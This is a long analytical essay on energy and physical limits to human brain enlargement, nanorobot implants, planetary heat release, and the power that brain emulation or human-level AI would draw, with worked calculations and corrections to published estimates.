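In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for any plan to improve the human body, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Natural selection has produced organs that no engineer can match, so if a larger brain brought only benefits, people would probably have one already. Anyone who proposes enlarging the brain should be able to explain why it hasn't already evolved to be larger.

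Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, updated the argument and described three kinds of satisfactory answer. Evolution may have lacked the materials or techniques needed for the change. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, and people may value something else. Or conditions may have changed, so a trade-off that suited hunter-gatherers no longer suits people today.

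They apply the third answer to the brain. Hunter-gatherers were often short of food, and the brain takes a fifth of an adult's energy. Bostrom and colleagues put the share in newborns at 60 per cent, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at 87 per cent, although both cite the same researcher. A larger brain would have made mother and child compete harder for food, and a larger head would have made birth more dangerous. Today most people in rich countries have plenty to eat, and surgeons can deliver a baby by caesarean section. A treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, would therefore pass the test.

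Drugs that reduce the need for sleep do not clearly pass this test. Sleep does more than save energy, and its other functions are poorly understood, so it is unclear whether modern life has made them less important.

Passing the test removes one reason for suspicion, but it does not show that a larger brain would think better. Bostrom and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in ability. That figure comes from people whose brains vary within the normal range and is weak evidence about a brain twice as large. Some of the old drawbacks also remain under modern conditions. Neither food nor surgery makes nerve fibres faster or thinner, so the evolutionary challenge still counts against a much larger brain.

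### The obstetric dilemma and the mother's metabolism

A human baby's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn attributed this to conflicting evolutionary pressures, with upright walking favouring a compact pelvis and a larger brain needing a wider birth canal. He called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma, and suggested that human babies are born with immature brains because a more developed head would not fit. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in a chimpanzee.

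Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, argued that the mother's energy supply sets the limit instead. They pointed out that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of a woman's weight, and that a newborn human's brain is 47 per cent larger than a newborn gorilla's. They calculated that a baby born with 40 per cent of its adult brain size would have a brain of 640 cubic centimetres instead of 350 to 400. The birth canal would have to be about 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range found among women today. In a study of 15 people, hip width did not predict how hard the hip muscles had to work in walking.

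Their own explanation starts from the observation that most people cannot burn more than about 2 to 2.5 times their resting energy use for weeks on end. A pregnant woman reaches twice her resting rate before pregnancy by the sixth month. By the ninth month, the growing fetus is close to pushing her above 2.1 times that rate, and another month would probably demand more than she could supply. Birth eases the demand because babies grow more slowly after they are born.

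The proposed ceiling rested on measurements of only 12 British women. To test it, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, combined 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. In four of the studies, average energy use rose above 2.1 times the resting rate, reaching 2.39 in one. On average, it kept rising until late pregnancy instead of levelling off. They also calculated that a fetus at 40 weeks would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms for its needs to reach a ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate, and 6.9 kilograms for a ceiling of 2.5. The studies used different methods and some were very small, but together they make a fixed ceiling at 2.1 unlikely.

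The case for a limit set by the pelvis has also changed, because the energy used in walking now looks like weak evidence for Washburn's idea. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) reanalysed earlier data in *There is an obstetrical dilemma* and found that wider hips raise this energy use, but only weakly. *Testing the limits* simulated hips wider than any human's and found that the muscles shared the load differently, with little effect on the total energy. However, a wide birth canal has other disadvantages. It raises the risk that the pelvic floor will fail to support the organs above it. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to measure 31,115 body scans in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, and linked larger birth canals to slower walking and more hip arthritis. Narrow canals bring a higher risk of obstructed labour and emergency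 caesareans, as *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* notes in summarising the same scans.

Grunstra and colleagues use these risks to explain why difficult births persist. A birth canal slightly too wide does a little harm, but one slightly too narrow can kill both mother and child. If the harm from extra width rises gradually, the best average width for the population still leaves some women with a canal that is too narrow.

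Other species show that walking upright is not the only possible cause of a tight fit between a baby's head and its mother's pelvis. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, found that humans have the tightest fit of any ape, but that squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have tighter ones. In squirrel monkeys, the baby's head is larger than the bony opening, and in one captive colony 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. In human ancestors, though, the pelvis seems to have mattered early. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* modelled births in australopithecines, relatives of early humans that walked upright but had small brains. Their pelvises were already too narrow for a baby born with as large a share of its adult brain size as a newborn ape has. A recent review, *An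 evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, attributes the timing of human birth to both metabolism and the pelvis.

Whether the mother's pelvis or her energy supply limits a newborn's brain size matters for a larger brain, because a caesarean avoids only the first limit. If the adult brain doubled in volume and the newborn's brain kept the same share of it, the baby's head would be about 26 per cent wider, or 11.3 centimetres across instead of 9. A surgeon could deliver that baby, but if metabolism sets the limit, the mother might not be able to carry it to term. The extra growth could instead happen after birth, when most brain growth already occurs. This would avoid both problems but keep the child dependent for longer, which Bostrom and colleagues consider much less risky now than it was for hunter-gatherers. Both proposed limits come from the way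 mammals reproduce.

### The food for twice as many neurons

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated the brain's energy use per neuron in six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human). She divided published measurements of the brain's glucose use by the number of neurons, which her group had estimated by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. The human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's, but energy use per neuron varied by only about 40 per cent across the six species and did not rise with brain size.

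The average comes to 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or 0.29 watts. For 86 billion neurons, that is 516 kilocalories a day:

516 kcal × 4,184 J/kcal ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 25 watts.

A brain with twice as many neurons would therefore need an extra 25 watts, or 516 kilocalories a day, which is the energy in about 130 grams of glucose. Someone who now eats 2,500 kilocalories a day would have to eat about a fifth more. This estimate of 25 watts for a normal brain is slightly higher than the usual 20 watts, partly because it uses the average for all six species. At 20 watts, the extra food would be about 410 kilocalories a day.

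The energy a larger brain needs depends heavily on which type of neuron is added. A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, where about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are. By Herculano-Houzel's averages, doubling only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex would add about 250 kilocalories a day (12 watts), while doubling the 69 billion in the cerebellum would add about 60 kilocalories a day (3 watts). Brain weight is a poor guide for the same reason. Elephants and whales have heavier brains than humans but fewer neurons in the cortex, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*.

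An extra 516 kilocalories would have been hard for a wild ape to find. Orangutans spend four to five hours a day feeding, and when fruit is scarce, females take in about 1,800 kilocalories a day and lose weight. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the orangutan brain needs 180 kilocalories a day, so doubling its neurons would take another 180. She suggests that human ancestors could feed larger brains only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

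*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the role of cooking. The mathematical model used to support that role assumes that early humans gathered calories at a rate estimated from ten species of primates that ate mostly plants. Meat and fat would have supplied more energy per hour of foraging. In both accounts, human ancestors had to get past the food limit, but the accounts differ on how they did it. For people with plenty of food today, 516 kilocalories is easy to obtain.

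Eating more does not necessarily give each neuron more energy, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a treatment to increase "available mental energy" might also pass their test, since it would mainly burn more calories. But Herculano-Houzel argues that neurons already work close to the limit of their energy supply. In awake people, visual stimulation raises energy production in the visual cortex by only 8 to 12 per cent, and anaesthesia that causes unconsciousness lowers the brain's energy use by about 45 per cent. If she is right, fuelling extra neurons would be easier than fuelling much more activity in the existing ones.

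### Doubling the brain's length in every direction

A brain that is twice as long, wide and high as a normal one has eight times the volume and, if its neurons are as densely packed, eight times as many neurons. The table compares it with a normal brain and with one that has twice the neurons, assuming the normal brain uses 25 watts. The crossing time is for a signal in a myelinated fibre one micrometre thick.

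| | Human brain | Twice the neurons | Twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 172 billion | 688 billion |
| Weight | 1.4 kg | 2.8 kg | 11.2 kg |
| Front to back | 15 cm | 19 cm | 30 cm |
| Surface, ignoring folds | 600 cm² | 950 cm² | 2,400 cm² |
| Power | 25 W | 50 W | 200 W |
| Food for the brain alone | 516 kcal/day | 1,030 kcal/day | 4,130 kcal/day |
| Heat flux if all heat left at the surface | 0.04 W/cm² | 0.05 W/cm² | 0.08 W/cm² |
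| Time for a signal to cross | 25 ms | 32 ms | 50 ms |

Power rises eightfold but surface area only fourfold, so the heat flux doubles to 0.08 watts per square centimetre. That is still low, and blood would carry most of the heat away, as it does now.

Supplying that much blood would be harder. Eight times the tissue would need 6 to 8 litres a minute, while an adult heart at rest pumps only about 5 litres to the whole body. Processing the food would also be difficult. If a person can sustain at most 2.5 times their resting energy use, someone who now burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest could manage 4,000 in total, slightly less than this brain alone would need. A differently built body might have a higher limit. An enlarged brain would reach the biological limits of the heart and digestion long before the physical limit on heat flux.

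For a brain built from human-sized cells, eight times the volume should need about eight times the power, or 200 watts, because neuron density changes little with brain size in primates. The trend across mammals gives a lower estimate. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that energy use rises with brain volume to the power of 0.86, so eight times the volume would need six times the power, or about 150 watts. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* gives the similar example that a brain 100 times larger uses 50 times the energy. Herculano-Houzel attributes this slower rise to the lower density of neurons in the larger brains of many mammals.

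Such a brain might still hold fewer neurons than the table shows. If the cortex followed Karbowski's rule for white matter, eight times the total volume would contain about 6.5 times as much grey matter and ten times as much white matter.

The larger brain would also be slower at thoughts that depend on signals from distant regions. If a task needed ten crossings in sequence, the signals would take half a second to travel instead of a quarter. Thicker fibres could restore the original crossing time, but they would take up even more space.

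### Machines inside the body

A person could also add computing machinery to their brain. Evolution never had the means to build such machinery, which is another of the answers to the evolutionary challenge. Some researchers have imagined nanorobots, machines about a micrometre across that would work inside the body. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) calculated how much heat they could safely release.

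He began with a single cell. A human cell 20 micrometres across normally produces 30 to 480 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). From the energy that cells appear to tolerate, he proposed a limit of a million watts per cubic metre of tissue. A cube 20 micrometres on each side has a volume of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres, so its limit is

(10⁶ W/m³) × (8 × 10⁻¹⁵ m³) = 8 × 10⁻⁹ W, or 8,000 picowatts.

That would warm the cell by only about a ten-thousandth of a degree, because heat escapes quickly from something so small. Freitas expects a simple nanorobot to use about 10 picowatts, so the heat limit alone would allow 800 of them in the cell, filling about a tenth of its volume.

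This limit applies only if the surrounding cells stay cool. If every cell in the body contained 800 nanorobots, they would produce tens of kilowatts of heat and the body would soon overheat. Freitas therefore proposed a limit of 100 watts for all the nanorobots in a body, about as much heat as a person produces at rest. During hard exercise, the body can produce 1,600 watts and its core warms by about 3.5 degrees. If warming is proportional to power, 100 watts would raise the temperature by about 0.2 degrees, less than it varies over a normal day. The 100-watt limit would allow 10 trillion nanorobots using 10 picowatts each, with a total volume of 10 cubic centimetres.

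Food would become a problem at about the same power. Nanorobots running on blood sugar would need about 2,000 kilocalories a day to produce 100 watts, which Freitas considers close to the most a person could conveniently add to their diet. Machines with an external power supply would avoid this limit but would still heat the body.

For parts of the body, he interpolated between the limits for a single cell and a whole body, so the permitted heat per cubic metre falls as the region grows. Applied to 1.4 litres of brain, his rule gives about 4 watts, enough for roughly five nanorobots per neuron. This figure is cautious, since at the brain's normal blood flow an extra 4 watts would warm the blood by less than a tenth of a degree. How much thinking 4 or 100 watts could add depends on the energy the machines use for each operation.

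The machines would also have to be spread out. Freitas considered a solid ball of nanorobots in air, each producing heat at the highest rate he thought safe for a single device, a billion watts per cubic metre. A ball with a radius of 0.22 millimetres would reach 1,070 kelvin, the temperature at which diamond burns, in about 1.4 seconds. Devices that produced a hundredth of the heat could form a ball with a hundred times the radius, or 2.2 centimetres. (The book prints 22 centimetres, which does not follow from its formula.) The limit inside the body is much stricter than this physical limit, because human tissue can survive only a narrow range of temperatures.

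### The planetary heat limit

If everyone used such machines, their combined heat could warm the Earth. Freitas put the most that human technology could safely release at about 10¹⁵ watts, which he called the hypsithermal limit. This is about 0.6 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet and about 80 times the power that humanity used in 1998. At 10⁷ watts per cubic metre, it would allow 10⁸ cubic metres of working nanorobots, with a mass of 10¹¹ kilograms. Shared among 10 billion people, that comes to 10 kilograms each, and the power available to each person is

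10¹⁵ W ÷ 10¹⁰ people = 10⁵ W, or 100 kilowatts.

This is a thousand times the power Freitas would allow inside the body, so nearly all of the 10 kilograms would have to operate outside it. The same power could run 4,000 human brains at 25 watts each.

The 10¹⁵-watt figure is a judgement about how much disturbance to accept. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 2 watts per square metre, roughly half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Freitas called it a "fairly liberal estimate" at a time when he still considered the evidence for global warming controversial. He also mentioned a stricter limit of 10¹³ watts, which would leave each person only 1 kilowatt and 100 grams of machinery.

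The source of the power also matters. In a mailing-list discussion of the limit, *Understanding nanotech* (1999), one participant noted that solar panels which reflect as much light as the plants they replace would add no heat, because the ground would have absorbed that sunlight anyway. He thought up to 10,000 kilowatts per person might be possible in principle. For 10 billion people, that would take more than half of the sunlight reaching the Earth and leave little for plants and the weather. His main point is still sound, because the limit of 10¹⁵ watts applies to additional heat, such as that from fusion reactors or from sunlight collected in space.

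The strictly physical limit is much higher. A surface at the Earth's present average temperature of 288 kelvin can radiate at most about 390 watts per square metre. Freitas calculated that if a perfect mirror kept out all sunlight and no atmosphere held in the heat, the planet could release about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts without getting warmer. That would give each of 10 billion people 20 megawatts, 200 times the earlier allowance.

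## A brain emulation or human-level AI: power estimates from terawatts to milliwatts

A brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. A human-level AI would match what people can do without copying anyone's brain. Published estimates of the power that one such mind would draw range from 10¹⁶ watts to 0.2 milliwatts, a spread of nearly twenty orders of magnitude.

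The estimates all rest on the same multiplication:

power = operations per second × energy per operation.

The highest estimate assumes 10²⁵ operations a second at about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules each. The lowest assumes 10¹⁷ operations a second at about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules each. The resulting power estimates differ by about 20 orders of magnitude, about eight from the number of operations and twelve from the energy per operation. Better hardware can reduce the energy per operation, but the number of operations a mind requires would still be uncertain.

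### Sandberg's estimates of 2009

Both extremes come from a March 2009 blog post in which Anders Sandberg considered how much energy people would need if they gave up their bodies and lived as software. Gizmodo's *OK, But Will The Inevitable Robotapocalypse Be Green?* reproduces his main calculations. He assumed that one mind needs between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. He later wrote in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that he chose such high numbers "just to be on the safe side".

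He started with the hardware of the day, IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer, which performed 376 million FLOP for each joule. At the lower end of his range, one mind would need

(10²² FLOP/s) ÷ (3.76 × 10⁸ FLOP/J) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹³ W.

This is slightly more than the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses today. The upper end is a thousand times higher, and exceeds Freitas's proposed limit on the total heat released by human technology. Sandberg noted that the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 10¹⁷ watts, would support only a few such minds.

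He then repeated the calculation for two more efficient kinds of hardware. A study for DARPA, the American military research agency, suggested that future supercomputers could achieve 10¹² FLOP per joule. Quantum-dot cellular automata, a proposed technology in which electrons push on their neighbours instead of flowing along wires, might reach 10¹⁹. The table compares his published results with the power implied by his own range of FLOP/s.

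| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Power at 10²² FLOP/s | Power at 10²⁵ FLOP/s | Sandberg's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 3.76 × 10⁸ | 27 TW | 27,000 TW | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ W |
| Projected supercomputer | 10¹² | 10 GW | 10 TW | "a dozen Hoover dams" |
| Quantum dots | 10¹⁹ | 1 kW | 1 MW | 200 to 2,000 W |

The Hoover Dam can generate about 2 gigawatts, so a dozen would supply roughly 25 gigawatts. That is enough only for minds near the bottom of Sandberg's range, and one at the top would need about 5,000 dams. The quantum-dot figure also covers only the low end, since 2,000 watts at 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule supports only 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Sandberg's later figures are therefore lower partly because he left out the more demanding minds.

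A few years later, the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf gave a similar estimate. He wrote that uploading one person with the technology of the time would take about as much power as China's Three Gorges Dam produces (quoted in Kanigan 2016). His total for 7.3 billion people was 1.4 × 10²⁰ watts, or 19 gigawatts each.

Computers have since reached the projected efficiency, at least for low-precision arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, after allowing for cooling, data movement and idle time. These chips mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Scientific supercomputers, which use 64 bits, are less efficient. El Capitan, an American machine from 2024, achieves 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, which is about 160 times Roadrunner's figure but only a seventeenth of the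 projected one.

### A mind at 77 kelvin

For his lowest estimate, Sandberg counted only erased bits, not arithmetic operations. A reversible computer can in principle avoid the Landauer limit for most of its work, but it must still erase some information to correct errors and interact with the outside world. Sandberg allowed one irreversible operation per synapse every millisecond, or 10¹⁷ per second for 10¹⁴ synapses.

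He put the resulting heat at 3 × 10⁻⁶ watts for each kelvin of temperature. At 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, this comes to about 0.0002 watts. The Landauer limit gives a lower figure:

10¹⁷ × (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × 0.693 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per kelvin,

or 0.00007 watts at 77 kelvin. Sandberg's result is three times too high for the number of operations he states. It would be right for 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so he may have used that number and rounded it when he wrote the post.

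The larger problem is that the figure leaves out the refrigerator, which has to pump this heat into a room at about 300 kelvin. If the computer releases heat Q at a temperature T₁, and the room is at a higher temperature T₂, even a perfect refrigerator needs work of

W = Q × (T₂/T₁ − 1).

All of this work also ends up as heat in the room, so the total is Q × T₂/T₁. At the Landauer limit, a computer that erases N bits a second produces Q = N × kT₁ ln 2, which makes the total

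(N × kT₁ ln 2) × (T₂/T₁) = N × kT₂ ln 2.

The computer's own temperature does not change the total power needed. For Sandberg's mind, the cooled computer releases 0.07 milliwatts of heat and the refrigerator needs another 0.21, for a total of 0.29 milliwatts. The same computer at room temperature, with no refrigerator, would also need 0.29 milliwatts.

Real refrigerators do worse than this. If one needed five times the ideal work, the cold computer would draw 1.1 milliwatts in total, four times as much as the warm one. Cooling can still be worthwhile because some devices, such as superconducting circuits, work only when cold.

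Cold surroundings do reduce the energy needed for computing, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic use this to explain why no alien civilisations are visible. Such civilisations may be dormant until the universe has cooled, when each joule will allow far more computing. Even before then, a computer in deep space could radiate its heat at 77 kelvin without refrigeration. At that temperature a perfectly radiating surface loses about 2 watts per square metre, so the mind in Sandberg's estimate would need less than half a square centimetre of surface, kept out of the sunlight.

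Sandberg acknowledged that cooling and manufacturing would add to his figure, but his main conclusion does not depend on a low operating temperature. At room temperature the figure is a third of a milliwatt, still about 70,000 times less than the brain uses. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that every other step can be reversible. In a 2015 essay, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg stressed that error correction erases every accidentally flipped bit, and that a computer must also spend energy on setting new memory to a known state. The number of bits involved depends on a machine that nobody has designed, so 10¹⁷ erasures a second is closer to an illustration than a forecast.

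### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, used the power consumption of computers to argue that machines would not rival human minds any time soon. He wrote that with the electronics of the time, a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts). He put the brain's power at 10 watts. Computers would therefore have to become 10¹² times more efficient, which would take 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling. He doubted that so many doublings were possible without a fundamental change in how computers work.

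Krauss did not say how many operations he thought a mind performs, so Sandberg worked backwards in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He put the average energy of a computer operation at 25 nanojoules (25 × 10⁻⁹ joules). Ten terawatts would then power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Most published estimates for the brain are lower, and a survey by the research group AI Impacts found a median of 10¹⁸. The only comparable estimate Sandberg could find is based on treating individual protein molecules as possible computing elements.

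Sandberg's figure of 25 nanojoules appears to contain a mistake. He divided 2.5 terawatts by 10²⁰ operations a second, but 2.5 terawatts was roughly the world's total electricity production. His essay of the previous year put general-purpose computing at one petawatt-hour a year, which is 0.11 terawatts. That gives 1.1 nanojoules per operation, so Krauss's 10 terawatts would power 9 × 10²¹ operations a second. The correction helps Sandberg's case, because it means Krauss credited the brain with even more computing. It also puts Krauss's estimate near the bottom of the range Sandberg used in 2009.

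Sandberg also tested the claim against what computers could already do. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that then ran most AI software, drew about 100 watts. If a mind needed 10 terawatts, that chip would have had one hundred-billionth (10⁻¹¹) of a mind's computing power. Yet such chips could transcribe speech tolerably well, and although understanding speech is a small part of what a brain does, it is surely more than a hundred-billionth of it.

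The figure of 120 years depends on the rate of improvement. Sandberg cited Koomey's law, an observed trend in which the energy used per computation halved every 1.57 years. At that rate, Krauss's 40 doublings of efficiency would take 63 years. Supercomputer efficiency rose 160-fold from Roadrunner to El Capitan in about 15 years, or roughly two years per doubling. At that pace, the 40 doublings would take about 80 years. AI chips have improved faster, partly by using less precise numbers.

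Sandberg's more general objection was that an AI need not do the brain's computing at all. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, because people have to hold each item in mind and move it deliberately. Simulating the neurons of someone sorting by hand would therefore be a poor way to estimate the energy a computer needs for the task. He also estimated that special-purpose hardware could save another factor of 10 to 100. The brain shows that a system can think on 20 watts, but other systems might need much more or much less. In his view, starting from an assumed number of brain operations "will give you any answer you want". For example, some people argue that conscious thought handles only about 40 bits a second. Erasing that many bits at room temperature takes at least 10⁻¹⁹ watts, a minimum too low to be useful for designing a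 power supply.

### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make a stronger claim than Krauss. They argue that a machine much more intelligent than humans is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because conventional chips would need more power than civilisation can supply. They estimate its power with a formula they call the Erasi equation (for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence"):

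E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they take as 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy computers need than brains for the same computing, and they estimate it at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of people the machine has to outperform, 8 billion. The last factor, s, is the margin by which it must outperform them. They set this at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is

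12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W,

which is about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. If the machine only has to outperform one person, G is 1 and the answer falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The power estimate depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts while simulating 10 million neurons, and needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts. Simulating it in real time would also require running about 30,000 times faster, which raises the power to about 8 × 10¹³ watts.

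(The published value of f is about four times too high for these inputs. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, but the paper has 9 × 10⁸. With the correct value, a machine that outperforms one person would need 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts instead of 9.7 × 10¹⁴. A factor of four makes no difference to the argument.)

The weakest assumption is that an intelligent machine must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a brain. Stiefel and Coggan defend it by analogy with a car and an ox, which are very different but do the same work when they pull a cart a given distance. They expect intelligence to be similar, so that no "clever codes" can avoid the brain's full complexity. But the work needed to pull a cart follows from the laws of mechanics, and no comparable law determines how much computing a thought requires. Physics sets a minimum energy for each erased bit, but not the number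 of bits a task must erase.

Because f is measured using a simulation, it also combines the inefficiency of the hardware with the extra work of calculating what happens inside each cell. Similarly, a computer that simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator uses vastly more energy for each sum than the calculator does, even if both contain the same kind of chip. That difference doesn't show how efficiently the computer could add the numbers directly.

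The paper's figures make it possible to separate the two. The simulation used 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10 million neurons, so a whole human brain in real time would need

(1.46 × 10¹⁵) × 10⁴ × (2.9 × 10⁴) ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

Sharma assumes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a brain, about 40 million times less than Stiefel and Coggan's figure. The Blue Brain computer also performed 5.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, about 185 times fewer than Sharma's figure for AI chips in 2026. Together, these differences explain why Stiefel and Coggan's estimate is 80 terawatts and Sharma's is 10 kilowatts. The power humanity uses today could run two billion brain-equivalents on Sharma's figures, but less than one on Stiefel and Coggan's.

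Their other two factors are also doubtful. They acknowledge that ten people working together do not produce ten times the thinking of one, but they still multiply by all 8 billion people. The threefold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains is a very loose guide to how much more computing a superintelligence would need than a human.

Stiefel and Coggan answer part of this in advance. They regard f as an underestimate because the simulation leaves out many processes in real cells, such as the chemical changes involved in learning. They also allow that a machine that reproduces what neurons do, without following the biology in detail, might use 1,000 times less power, or about 80 gigawatts for one human mind. That is still enormous, but they give no calculation that would rule out a larger saving. They do not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they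 suggest that computers built from organic molecules, on the same principles as living cells, might match the brain's efficiency.

### One mind on the chips of 2026

The power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on how detailed the model is. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one second of activity. A simpler model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the same firing patterns with 13,000 FLOP. Running the detailed model for each of 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and running the simple one would take 10¹⁹. If one copy of the simple model per neuron were enough, 10¹¹ neurons would take only 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, these three emulations would draw about 1 gigawatt, 10 megawatts and 1.3 kilowatts.

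*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt to narrow this range. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, including Wolpert and Riedel, and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. The first adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses well enough to reproduce what it can do. The second scales up from a part whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina. The third uses the Landauer limit to set a ceiling based on the brain's energy use. The fourth, which he covered only briefly, looks at how much information the brain's parts exchange.

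He gave most weight to modelling neurons and synapses, and found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. The Blue Brain figure is 400 times higher than 10²¹.

Carlsmith's range applies to a machine that performs tasks as well as a brain. An emulation has to reproduce one particular person's brain, which could take much more detail, so Sandberg's higher numbers could still be right for an emulation. Carlsmith also stresses that the evidence is far from conclusive and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

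The next table converts these numbers into power for 2026 chips. The middle column uses Sharma's sustained figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule. The last column uses the peak of Nvidia's R200, about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which the chip can reach only when it uses 4-bit numbers and half the values it multiplies are zeros it can skip.

| Operations per second | Power at 10¹² FLOP/J | Power at the R200's peak |
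|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10 W | 0.4 W |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 1 kW | 40 W |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 100 kW | 4 kW |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | 1 GW | 40 MW |
| 4 × 10²³ (Blue Brain simulation in real time) | 400 GW | 16 GW |
| 10²⁵ (top of Sandberg's 2009 range) | 10 TW | 400 GW |

A mind running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater and 50 times as much as the brain. One R200 chip uses about 2 kilowatts, so it could do the arithmetic alone.

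It could not supply the memory. Carlsmith's estimates assume that a machine has all the storage and data transfer it needs, and he warns that these are often the tighter constraint. Izhikevich once simulated a network the size of a human brain but could not store the 10,000 terabytes of data describing its synapses, so his program had to recompute the connections at every step.

Sharma puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. The R200 can read about 22 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading that much data once would take about 45 seconds. In Meier's estimate, each synapse receives a signal about once a second. If a machine had to look up every synapse once a second, it would need at least 45 chips drawing about 90 kilowatts, even though one chip could do the arithmetic. Holding all the data could take many more chips. A design that looked up only the synapses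 in use, or that stored knowledge more compactly, would need fewer chips and less power.

Signal delay hardly matters for a mind running at human speed. A spike takes about 25 milliseconds to cross the brain in a thin myelinated fibre. Light in an optical fibre travels 5,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a continent could still match the brain's longest delays. Even in the millisecond that a signal takes to cross a synapse, light travels 200 kilometres through optical fibre. These distances shrink in proportion as the mind runs faster.

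The heat from a kilowatt is not hard to remove either. If a one-kilowatt machine were the size of a brain, the heat flux through its surface would be about 1.7 watts per square centimetre, the same as for the one-metre cube described earlier. About 1.4 litres of water a minute, warming by 10 degrees, would carry the heat away. A mind that needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is limited by the energy that present chips use to calculate and move data, which is an engineering problem.

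### How much more efficient computers could become

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, estimates how far that engineering could go. For chips of the present kind, it uses the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues calculated. For the limit set by physics, it estimates how many bits each arithmetic operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards 8 bits, and the steps in between discard a few more, so Forethought assumes 10 erasures per FLOP. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature, so the ceiling is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought takes 10¹³ FLOP per joule as today's efficiency, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

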